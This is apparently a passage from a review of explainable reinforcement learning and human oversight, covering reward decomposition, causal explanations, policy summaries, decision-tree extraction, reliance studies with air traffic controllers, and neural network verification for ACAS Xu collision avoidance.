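Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, spotted a real fault in the agent's estimates. The bars showed heavy predicted penalties for harming allies even when the agent was attacking an enemy. The cause was the training method, SARSA, which learns the value of the policy as it behaves during training, including its random actions. Some of those actions had hit allies, and the agent's estimates still included the penalties after training, when it no longer acted randomly. It is a good result that non-experts could see from the bars that something was odd, though most of the people who saw them did not mention it.

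### When the explanations did not help

A better description did not lead to better predictions overall. Accuracy varied widely between decisions; random guessing would be right 25% of the time. No group improved over the session, and no explanation was best throughout.

| Situation | Predictions |
|---|---|
| The agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones (2 decisions) | Every group scored 25% or less |
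| The agent attacked an enemy elsewhere and did not save a friend (1 decision) | 77% of participants were wrong |
| Three decisions, including one where the agent simply attacked the weakest enemy | The group with both explanations did worst, the group with none did best |
| Four easy decisions | At least 75% of the group with no explanation were right |

In one of the first two situations, everybody who had only reward bars was wrong. The deciding factor was the agent's own health, which the saliency maps showed more clearly than the bars did. In the third situation, people without explanations could apply a simple rule, such as "it attacks whatever has the lowest health", while people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen and ended up rejecting the right answer.

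The group given both explanations also took longer at every decision than one would expect from adding up the extra time each explanation needed alone. It ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though the limit was at least eight minutes. An operator who has only seconds to decide could not use a display like this one.

Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so their predictions measured what they had learned from earlier explanations. A clinician or controller would see the bars together with the proposal and have to judge whether to accept it. That may be easier than predicting, because the bars would show which consideration was decisive, but Anderson and colleagues did not test it.

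### Chains of cause and effect in StarCraft II

Reward bars show how much reward an action is expected to bring but not how the action leads to it. In StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, a player builds supply depots to support more soldiers, who then destroy enemy units and buildings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an agent's actions through such chains of cause and effect.

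A person first draws a graph of the quantities in the game, with arrows showing which quantities affect others and through which actions. The StarCraft II graph had nine quantities and four actions. While the agent trains, a regression model estimates the strength of each effect from the agent's experience. To answer "Why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports only the first and last links, since a long chain would overwhelm people.

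The program answers "Why not that action?" by working out when the other action would have been right and reporting how those conditions differ from the present ones. In an example from the paper, the agent has one supply depot and would need three before building barracks became the better choice. The program's answer to "Why not build barracks?" is that the agent needs more supply depots so that it can destroy more enemy units and buildings.

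Madumal and colleagues tested this on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of an agent playing and could ask why, or why not, about its actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so the maximum score was 16, and always answering "I don't know" would earn 8.

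| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which quantity the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given the simpler causal chain scored significantly higher than those in either of the last two rows, but participants given the detailed version did not. The means barely changed when the researchers gave no credit for "I don't know", so people with the causal chain got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right and people with no explanation about 4.2. Participants rated the chain more complete and satisfying than the explanation in the third row, but it made no significant difference to their trust in the agent. Madumal and colleagues suggest, among other reasons, that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case participants were right not to trust it more.

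The graph describes how the game works, and a person drew it without looking inside the policy. The researchers tested the fitted model by using it to predict the agent's next action. It was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose actions vary continuously. Even 95% accuracy is little evidence about the agent's goal, because every chain is built to end at a reward. An agent that had learned the wrong goal, such as the CoinRun agent that always ran to the right, would still get an explanation that ended with the coin.

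A later paper, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023), removes the need to draw the graph by finding the arrows from data the agent generates during training. In a StarCraft II task about building soldiers, the method found no link between the number of workers and the amount of money, although workers gather the money. The agent had not tried building enough extra workers for the effect to show. A graph drawn from an agent's experience will have gaps wherever the agent has not explored, and a certifier is likely to have the most questions about those situations.

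*CausalXRL* (2026) provides one causal graph for the agent's general strategy, covering both its own side and the enemy's, and another for its individual decisions. Participants who had the graph for individual decisions answered multiple-choice questions more accurately, which fits Madumal and colleagues' result. Unlike the participants in 2019, they also gave high ratings for trust, though high trust is desirable only if the agents deserve it.

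### Summaries of an agent's most consequential moments

Someone deciding whether to use an agent at all needs to know how it behaves in general, and hours of video would contain long stretches in which nothing much depends on its choices. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick out the moments where the choice matters most. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

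I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

If Pac-Man's possible moves in an empty corridor are worth 50, 49 and 48, the importance of that moment is 2, the difference between the best and worst moves. If a ghost is close and the moves are worth 60, 55 and 5, the importance is 55. The program plays 50 games, keeps the five most important moments, and shows each in a clip of 40 steps so that people can see what led up to it. Because the most important moments are often similar, a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

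To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with the important moments as with the opening moments of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening moments worked worst for the pair that should have been easiest, because the best agent took more risks early on and people mistook this for bad play. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the basic version again beat random clips, with odds about 3 times as high. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than the basic version only on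 the hardest pair.

These benefits are clear and come from a task with a known right answer. But the agent's own value estimates determine what goes into the summary. If an agent wrongly estimates that all its moves near a ghost are equally good, that state gets an importance of zero and is left out. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important. They add that the measure does not show how often a situation occurs, and that it makes less sense when there are many possible actions, since the worst may be one no agent would ever take.

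Summaries can also make agents look more alike than they are. *I Don't Think So* (2021) summarises the situations in which two agents choose different actions, because agents may act similarly in the most important states and still differ greatly in overall ability. This would suit a certifier who has to compare an updated agent with the approved version. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds reward bars to the clips, so that people see both what the agent did and which rewards favoured those actions.

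### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the ball left of the paddle?", in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) describe VIPER, a method for copying a trained network into such a tree. They wanted policies whose properties a computer could check, and did not test whether people understood the trees.

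VIPER lets the network play and records what it does in each state. It trains a tree on these records and then lets the tree play. Because the tree makes different mistakes, it reaches states that the network would not have reached. VIPER adds what the network would do in those states to the records and trains a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the tree that performs best. States where a wrong action would do more harm count for more, based on what is in effect Amir and Amir's measure of importance. An older method without this weighting needed 7,967 nodes (questions and final actions) to play the Atari game Pong perfectly, while VIPER needed 769.

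| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A copy can score as well as the original and still lose a game that the original would not. In simplified Pong, both the tree and the network had a perfect average score over 50 games. A program that checks all possible games then found one that the tree would lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not lose in that case, so copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues corrected the tree by adding a question, and the program then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

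The opposite can also happen. In an example constructed by Bastani and colleagues, one copy earns nothing despite disagreeing with the original policy in only one state, while another earns nearly the maximum despite disagreeing almost everywhere. A copy's score therefore can't be inferred from its rate of agreement, or vice versa.

The tree's differences from the network are harmless if the tree replaces the network, as Bastani and colleagues intend, and is itself safe. But if the network stays in use and the tree serves as an explanation, the tree gives a false account of what the system will do wherever the two disagree. A certifier would then need to know in which states they disagree, and a proof about the tree would not carry over to the network.

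People may not be able to read the tree either. A tree of 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 final actions. Someone might trace one decision by answering only nine or ten questions, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, which builds trees without regard to readability. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that some of this size is unnecessary, because VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance.

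### How often researchers ask people

VIPER has no user study, which is typical. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers in this field routinely leave people out of their evaluations, and that those who do involve people often ask only for opinions, such as how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes questionnaires about understanding as a common starting point.

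Such opinions have repeatedly been a poor guide. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, on the pair where seeing the important moments helped participants most, they were no more confident with those moments than with random clips. In the goal-identification test by Towers and colleagues, people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to use and how well they understood it did not correlate with their accuracy. Even with the video, the best of the four explanations, only 11 of the 100 participants got all four of their questions right.

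Some newer studies set tasks with correct answers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and asked them to find the causes of an agent's failures. *xSRL* (2024) recruited 270 people to judge safe and unsafe agents from different explanations, and paid them for each correct answer. Both tasks are closer to a developer's or certifier's work than predicting the next move in a game is.

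The best-supported result so far is that people benefit from seeing what an action leads to. The two most successful explanations in Towers and colleagues' test were the two that concerned the future, and causal chains helped people in both the 2019 and 2026 studies. However, Anderson and colleagues' reward bars also concerned the future and did not reliably improve predictions. These experiments used different games, questions and agents, so they don't show which method is best. Their participants also predicted moves, named goals or chose between agents, while an operator has to accept or reject a particular proposal and live with the consequences.

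## Air traffic controllers and the advice they must accept or reject

Researchers call it over-reliance when an operator accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when an operator rejects correct advice. Most experiments on whether explanations prevent these mistakes have used members of the public doing short online tasks. Experiments with air traffic controllers are fewer and smaller, but they test people who judge traffic as part of their job.

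### Accepting more advice without judging it better

An explanation can improve people's results without helping them spot a single mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who follow everything an accurate system suggests will perform well, although they are merely complying. It helps to separate two rates. Suppose that a share p of the advice is right, and that a person accepts a share r of the right advice and a share w of the wrong advice. The share of correct decisions is then

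p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − w).

Someone who judges advice well accepts correct advice at a high rate (r) and wrong advice at a low rate (w). The two rates are equal if they accept advice at random.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants given more information followed an AI's advice more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed or overrode it correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who also saw explanations and 66.9% for those who saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The published figures imply that, across all groups, participants accepted 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice. Raising both rates by ten percentage points would increase the share of correct decisions by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points,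 about as much as the experiment found. Accepting all the advice would have been correct 75% of the time, more than any group achieved.

Such a score also weights every mistake equally. For a controller, accepting a proposal that sends two aircraft towards each other is far worse than rejecting a good one. The following invented figures are for 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The last column assigns 1 penalty point for each right proposal rejected and 20 for each wrong one accepted.

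| Explanation | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Correct decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 12 | 72 | 16 + 240 = 256 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 15 | 77 | 8 + 300 = 308 |
| Checkable | 72 | 4 | 88 | 8 + 80 = 88 |

The persuasive explanation produces more correct decisions than no explanation, but it also costs more, because three more wrong proposals get through.

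### When checking is cheap

Many early experiments that found explanations helpful used an AI far more accurate than the participants. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. Anything that made people follow the AI more would have improved their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. One of the researchers was Ribeiro, who had led the husky experiment.

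Researchers recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who received advice also saw how confident the AI was, and some saw an explanation too. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted phrases, chosen either by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the law questions, it was a short argument written by a researcher.

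On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's advice and its confidence, they reached 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. With highlighting for the AI's answer, they reached 88%. No explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the advice and confidence in any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right, so the losses when it was wrong largely cancelled the gains when it was right. Book reviews were a partial exception, because highlighting raised accuracy by 5% on the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were easy to see and people learned to discount the AI.

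Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the advice is of limited use to people who can't find the right answer themselves. The phrases a researcher chose did not significantly help either, so better explanations of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem.

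*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that whether explanations reduce overreliance depends on how much effort it takes to check them. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will often skip the check and trust the AI. The experiments used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

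A highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, 50 squares by 50, because following a line is much easier than searching a large maze. Writing the same route in words ("left, up, right") did not help. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer instead of one cent.

When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong answers each, so the true rate could still be several per cent. The mazes were also unusually favourable because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas a real system might give a wrong answer with an explanation that contains none.

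These results are consistent once we consider what a person can do with the explanation. A route through a maze is evidence for the answer, and anyone can check it against the walls. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but a person must still read the rest to know whether they are representative. The highlights can be completely accurate about what influenced the AI without giving the person an easy way to check its answer.

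Experiments with language models have found similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises one in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself, which both give readers something to check. In another experiment, with 400 participants, three warnings or changes of presentation reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

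### What the averages show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

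The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When the AI was better, the combination of person and AI did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). One of the pooled studies used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This gives some reason for optimism about controllers, who are experts.

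A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same pattern, with people and AI together doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Those gains could come from people following a more accurate AI more often, and the comparison is exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

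### Advice in a controller's own style

A controller watches the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, and gives pilots instructions, called clearances, to turn, climb or descend. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict is a pair of aircraft on course to break both limits. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that today's tools predict flight paths and point out conflicts but do not suggest how to resolve them.

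There are usually several safe ways to resolve a conflict, and controllers have their own preferences. To test what makes controllers accept advice, the European MUFASA project showed 16 of them replays of their own earlier solutions, presented as a computer's proposals. They accepted these more often and more quickly than solutions in a different style. Yet they sometimes rejected their own solutions, so rejection alone is poor evidence that a proposal was bad. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, ran simulations with 14 controllers to find out why this happened. One possible reason was bias against the supposed source.

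A later project, MAHALO, varied both the style of the advice and how much the display explained. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sets out four kinds of AI in a grid. Advice in an unfamiliar style is "stupid" if the controller cannot see the reason for it and "peculiar" if she can. Advice in her own style is "confusing" without a reason and "perfect" with one.

Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report the experiments, in which 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden took part. The analysis covers 32 of them. Each first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they came back and received three kinds of advice:

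- **Personal** advice imitated the controller's own solutions.
- **Group** advice came from a model trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- **Optimised** advice came from reinforcement learning that ignored the controllers' preferences.

There were also three displays. The first showed only the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would cause a conflict. The third added text giving the distance at which the two aircraft would pass. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, A and B.

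| Site and scenario | Advice with significantly higher agreement |
|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised, compared with personal and group |
| Italy, B | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised, compared with group |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group, compared with optimised |

These results only partly support Westin and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. Personal advice beat the alternatives in some comparisons but lost to optimised advice in Italy. The optimised advice also differed between countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a gap of about 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came late and aimed for about 10.5. The personal advice was imperfect too, because the researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller and instead built the advice from patterns in six solutions per scenario.

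More explanation had no significant overall effect, though acceptance tended to fall. Westin and colleagues think this is because the fuller displays let controllers see that the system was aiming for a different distance from the one they preferred. In Italian scenario B, with the fullest display, controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised distance typically left that distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. The researchers made many such comparisons, with only seven or nine people on each side. If they compared every measure, display and scenario, they ran 84 tests and would expect about four significant results by chance, compared with the eleven they report.

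A good explanation may rightly reduce acceptance if it shows a controller that a proposal doesn't suit her. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that displays should aim for understanding instead of agreement. But none of the three kinds of advice was deliberately unsafe, so MAHALO cannot show whether a clearer display helps controllers catch a dangerous proposal.

### Controllers examine two agents

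Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs air traffic control for flights crossing British airspace. It has built a detailed simulation of that airspace and several agents to control the aircraft in it. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and another, Falcon, searches for the best set of routes for all the aircraft together.

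In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching the two agents. For any aircraft, the screen marked the others that the agent was taking into account. With Falcon, it also drew the planned routes. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a danger. The controllers saw at once that the speed difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and judged Hawk too cautious.

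This display made checking easy, because controllers could compare the marked aircraft with the ones they would have chosen. It did not always give them the reason for a decision, and they could not understand why Hawk kept steering one aircraft that could have returned to its own route. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but a lot to interpret. Seeing the reasons did not guarantee trust either, since the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not give the number of controllers, and nobody had to accept or reject a proposal.

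Carvell and colleagues assessed the same agents with a version of the basic course for trainee controllers. Instructors watched three half-hour exercises and wrote reports, and a certified assessor gave the final grades. Hawk failed all four subjects in January 2025 and, after changes based on the reports, passed three in August. Neither agent has passed Safety. Hawk kept aircraft apart throughout, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Ensuring separation means making sure that aircraft will stay apart even if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. The instructors found these weaknesses by watching the agent's behaviour, without any explanation from it.

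### A learned agent with 8,320 parameters

A third Bluebird agent learned by reinforcement learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study in assurance, describes a hypothetical live trial of this agent, which is still in simulation. The agent would propose turns and altitude changes for aircraft in one sector near London, and a controller would accept, change or reject each proposal before speaking to the pilot. The scenario assumes the agent has passed the trainee course, but Carvell and colleagues' results cover only Hawk and Falcon. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) says the project is aiming for a live "shadow" trial.

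The agent's network has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 8,320 parameters (its weights and constants), which would fit on a few printed pages. Its inputs are also easy to name: bearings and distances to other aircraft, differences in altitude, the time since the last action, and how far each aircraft is from its route. But no single parameter stands for a rule such as "turn the slower aircraft", and the printout would not include the rewards used to train the network, which were for keeping aircraft apart, keeping them on route, and giving few instructions.

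Even one proposal can combine several of the network's outputs. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network chooses small steps, such as a slight turn, in short bursts, and a separate program combines each burst into one realistic clearance. If four steps of 5 degrees made up a turn of 20 degrees, a feature attribution for one step would explain only a quarter of the turn proposed to the controller.

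Hawk's rules identify the aircraft that matter, so a screen can mark them directly. The learned network doesn't list them, so someone would have to estimate which ones matter, for instance by moving an aircraft in the input and recording how the proposal changes, and then test whether the estimate reflects how the network produced its proposal.

Suppose the agent proposes turning aircraft A 15 degrees right because aircraft B is converging with it. Three people would need different information about that turn.

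When a system advises a controller to turn an aircraft, she needs to know which other aircraft prompted the advice, how close the two would come with and without the turn, and why the first aircraft should turn now. She can check most of this on her radar. The wording must match the standard phrases she uses with pilots, or she'll lose time translating it.

An engineer investigating a bad proposal needs the exact inputs, the probabilities of the other actions, and the value estimates, because the fault could lie in the rewards, in traffic missing from the training, or in late radar data. The case study suggests contrastive explanations, such as "the agent would not have proposed the turn if B had been 5 nautical miles further away." The engineer can test that claim in the simulator by moving B and running the network again. Even if the claim is true, it only describes how the network behaves,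 and the turn could still be unsafe.

The regulator, in Britain the Civil Aviation Authority, needs evidence of how the agent behaves in many kinds of traffic, measured against the standards for human controllers. It also needs records of who chose the rewards and why. If the designers gave too little weight to a rare danger, the agent will be wrong in the same way every time, and explanations of individual turns may never reveal the error.

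Some faults would not show up in any of these explanations. If a radar feed freezes, the agent will base its proposal on old positions, and an explanation computed from the same positions will look consistent with the proposal.

### Why a falling value estimate is not a safety margin

The agent's critic continuously estimates the future reward, and the case study proposes showing a sudden drop as a warning. A drop means only that the critic expects less reward, which may have nothing to do with safety. In these invented figures, a loss of separation costs 100 points:

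| Situation | Separation | Route | Instructions | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sector | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Safe, but with several long detours | 0 | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| One chance in 100 of losing separation | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The detours lower the estimate by 6, while the real danger lowers it by only 1. An alarm set at a drop of 3 would therefore go off only for the detours, which are safe. Splitting the estimate into its parts, as the reward bars did in the strategy game, would give separation its own figure, but that figure would still be an estimate.

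Discounting also hides dangers that build slowly. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 50 steps away counts for only 8% of its size, so it barely changes the critic's estimate at first. The critic learned from simulated traffic and may be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where a warning would matter most. In CoinRun, the critic and the actor even learned different things.

A safety margin, by contrast, is a physical quantity, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft in the next ten minutes. A program can calculate it from positions and speeds without the network. According to the case study, nobody should rely on the value estimate for supervision until researchers have compared it with real outcomes. Aircraft rarely lose separation in live traffic, so most of that comparison would have to come from simulation.

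### Reading an explanation while watching traffic

Two aircraft heading towards each other, each flying at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If a controller spends 15 seconds reading, they come 4 nautical miles closer, which is most of the minimum separation allowed between them, and she hasn't looked at the rest of the sector in that time.

People often suggest explanations as a way to keep operators involved. When automation works well, a controller gradually shifts from making decisions to watching, and people who only watch lose track of the situation. Regular explanations might keep her thinking about the traffic, but reading them takes her attention away from it. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) addresses this by treating step-by-step explanations as essential for validation but an unnecessary burden in routine work. Its display lets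 controllers and instructors replay each step the agent took to resolve a conflict.

There is little direct evidence on how large the burden would be. In the strategy game, people given two kinds of explanation often ran out of time, but they were not controllers. The MAHALO controllers did not report significantly more workload with fuller displays. However, the test was easier than a busy sector would be, because each run contained one conflict, an agent handled the routine tasks, and the simulator paused after each response while the controllers filled in their ratings.

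### Testing the assurance argument

The case study's top claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable enough for controllers to supervise it, engineers to oversee its development, and regulators to evaluate it. This is narrower than a claim that the trial is safe. Four strategies support it:

1. **Rewards.** Split the reward into its parts and show which priorities the agent has learned, and how its behaviour changes with different weights.
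2. **Workload.** Show that explanations help controllers follow the traffic and make decisions without distracting them.
3. **Monitoring.** Establish in advance where the agent performs well, then watch for unfamiliar traffic, falling value estimates and uncertain choices, and return to manual control if necessary.
4. **Governance.** Set out who is responsible, who can stop the trial, and how to record and review what happens.

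The fourth would include monitoring how often controllers override the agent. A falling rate could mean that the agent is improving or that controllers have stopped checking. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, about two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice, so the override rate alone is weak evidence of how well people are supervising.

The workload strategy deals most directly with accepting and rejecting proposals. It suggests using workload ratings, response times with and without explanations, and an analysis of how the timing and form of explanations fit the controller's work as evidence. All of this evidence could look favourable while safety got worse. A persuasive explanation might well lead controllers to stop checking proposals, so that they answered faster and felt less strain but accepted more bad proposals.

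A better test would put known bad proposals into the simulator. One group of controllers would see only the proposals, a second would also see the aircraft concerned and the predicted distances, and a third would see reasons in words. The researchers would record how much right and wrong advice each group accepted. To measure how much reading distracts controllers, they would also add a conflict elsewhere in the sector that the agent did not mention, and time how long controllers took to notice it.

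Such a test would have to be large. If controllers accept 30% of bad proposals without explanations and 15% with them, the usual formula gives about 120 bad proposals per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would need more if each controller's decisions tend to be similar. If the agent is wrong once in 100 proposals, 120 bad proposals means 12,000 proposals per group. MAHALO collected 576 responses in total. Making one proposal in ten bad would reduce the number to 1,200 per group, but controllers who often see bad proposals will be more suspicious than they would be in service. The researchers could vary the rate to measure this effect.

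If the second group rejected more bad proposals and still noticed the other conflict, that would provide the evidence needed to support the workload strategy. If an explanation made controllers accept more bad proposals, those running the trial should leave it off the live display and keep it for engineers and instructors to study after the traffic has gone.

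## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties without explaining decisions

A collision avoidance system is the last safeguard when two aircraft have come too close, and it may have only seconds to act. Nobody can study an explanation in that time, so the evidence that the system is safe has to exist before the flight. Researchers produced some of that evidence for one set of experimental neural networks by mathematical proof, without finding out why the networks give the advice they do.

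### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems designed to warn aircraft of collisions. Every second, the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, chooses one of five turn advisories for its own aircraft, the "ownship": clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees a second. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

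The original design uses a table of scores instead of a neural network. Engineers calculate a score for each advisory in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from later situations to earlier ones. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report that the table covers 120 million situations with five scores each. These 600 million numbers take up over 2 gigabytes, even after the table was thinned out from one that filled hundreds of gigabytes. Existing aircraft computers need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new computers is slow and expensive.

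Julian and Kochenderfer's group first tried replacing the table with decision trees. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations. A 2.4-megabyte neural network did so in only 2%, but took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. The researchers therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. In 10 million simulated encounters, the chance of a near mid-air collision was 1.45 in 10,000 with the final networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table.

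Simulations like these estimate average risk, but they cannot rule out a bad advisory in a situation nobody simulated. The networks accept any distance, angle or speed, including values between the table's entries.

### A property as a region and a condition

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have and built a solver to check them. In words, the third property is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network will not answer "clear of conflict". To make this precise, they defined a region of inputs:

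- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The intruder lies within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the ownship's by at least 3.10 radians, where π, about 3.14, would be exactly opposite.
- The ownship flies at 980 feet a second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster.

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest of the five scores. In these networks, the lowest score indicates the best advisory.

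The region contains infinitely many points, so nobody can test them all. Instead, the solver looks for a violation, a point in the region where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it finds one, anybody can check it by running the network on that point. If it shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

### Splitting each unit into two cases

The search is possible because these networks are nearly linear. Each hidden unit applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which has two linear cases: it turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Once the solver has assumed a case for every unit, the network reduces to a set of linear equations. The solver can then use the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, to check whether a violation is possible under those assumptions.

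Here is an invented network with one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x).

Its output is a margin, m = h₁ + h₂ − 0.4, which stands for the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest score of any turn. The property is that m is always above zero, so any x for which m ≤ 0 violates it.

Each hidden unit can take values from 0 to 1, so a rough calculation puts m somewhere between −0.4 and 1.6. That doesn't settle the question. But 1 − x is never negative in this region, so h₂ is always 1 − x and needs no split. The other unit changes its behaviour at x = 0.5, which leaves two cases:

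| Case | h₁ | m | A violation would need | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 − x | x ≥ 0.6 | No |
| x ≥ 0.5 | 2x − 1 | x − 0.4 | x ≤ 0.4 | No |

Both cases lead to a contradiction, which proves the property for every x from 0 to 1. If the constant were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the first case would allow violations, such as m = −0.05 at x = 0.45.

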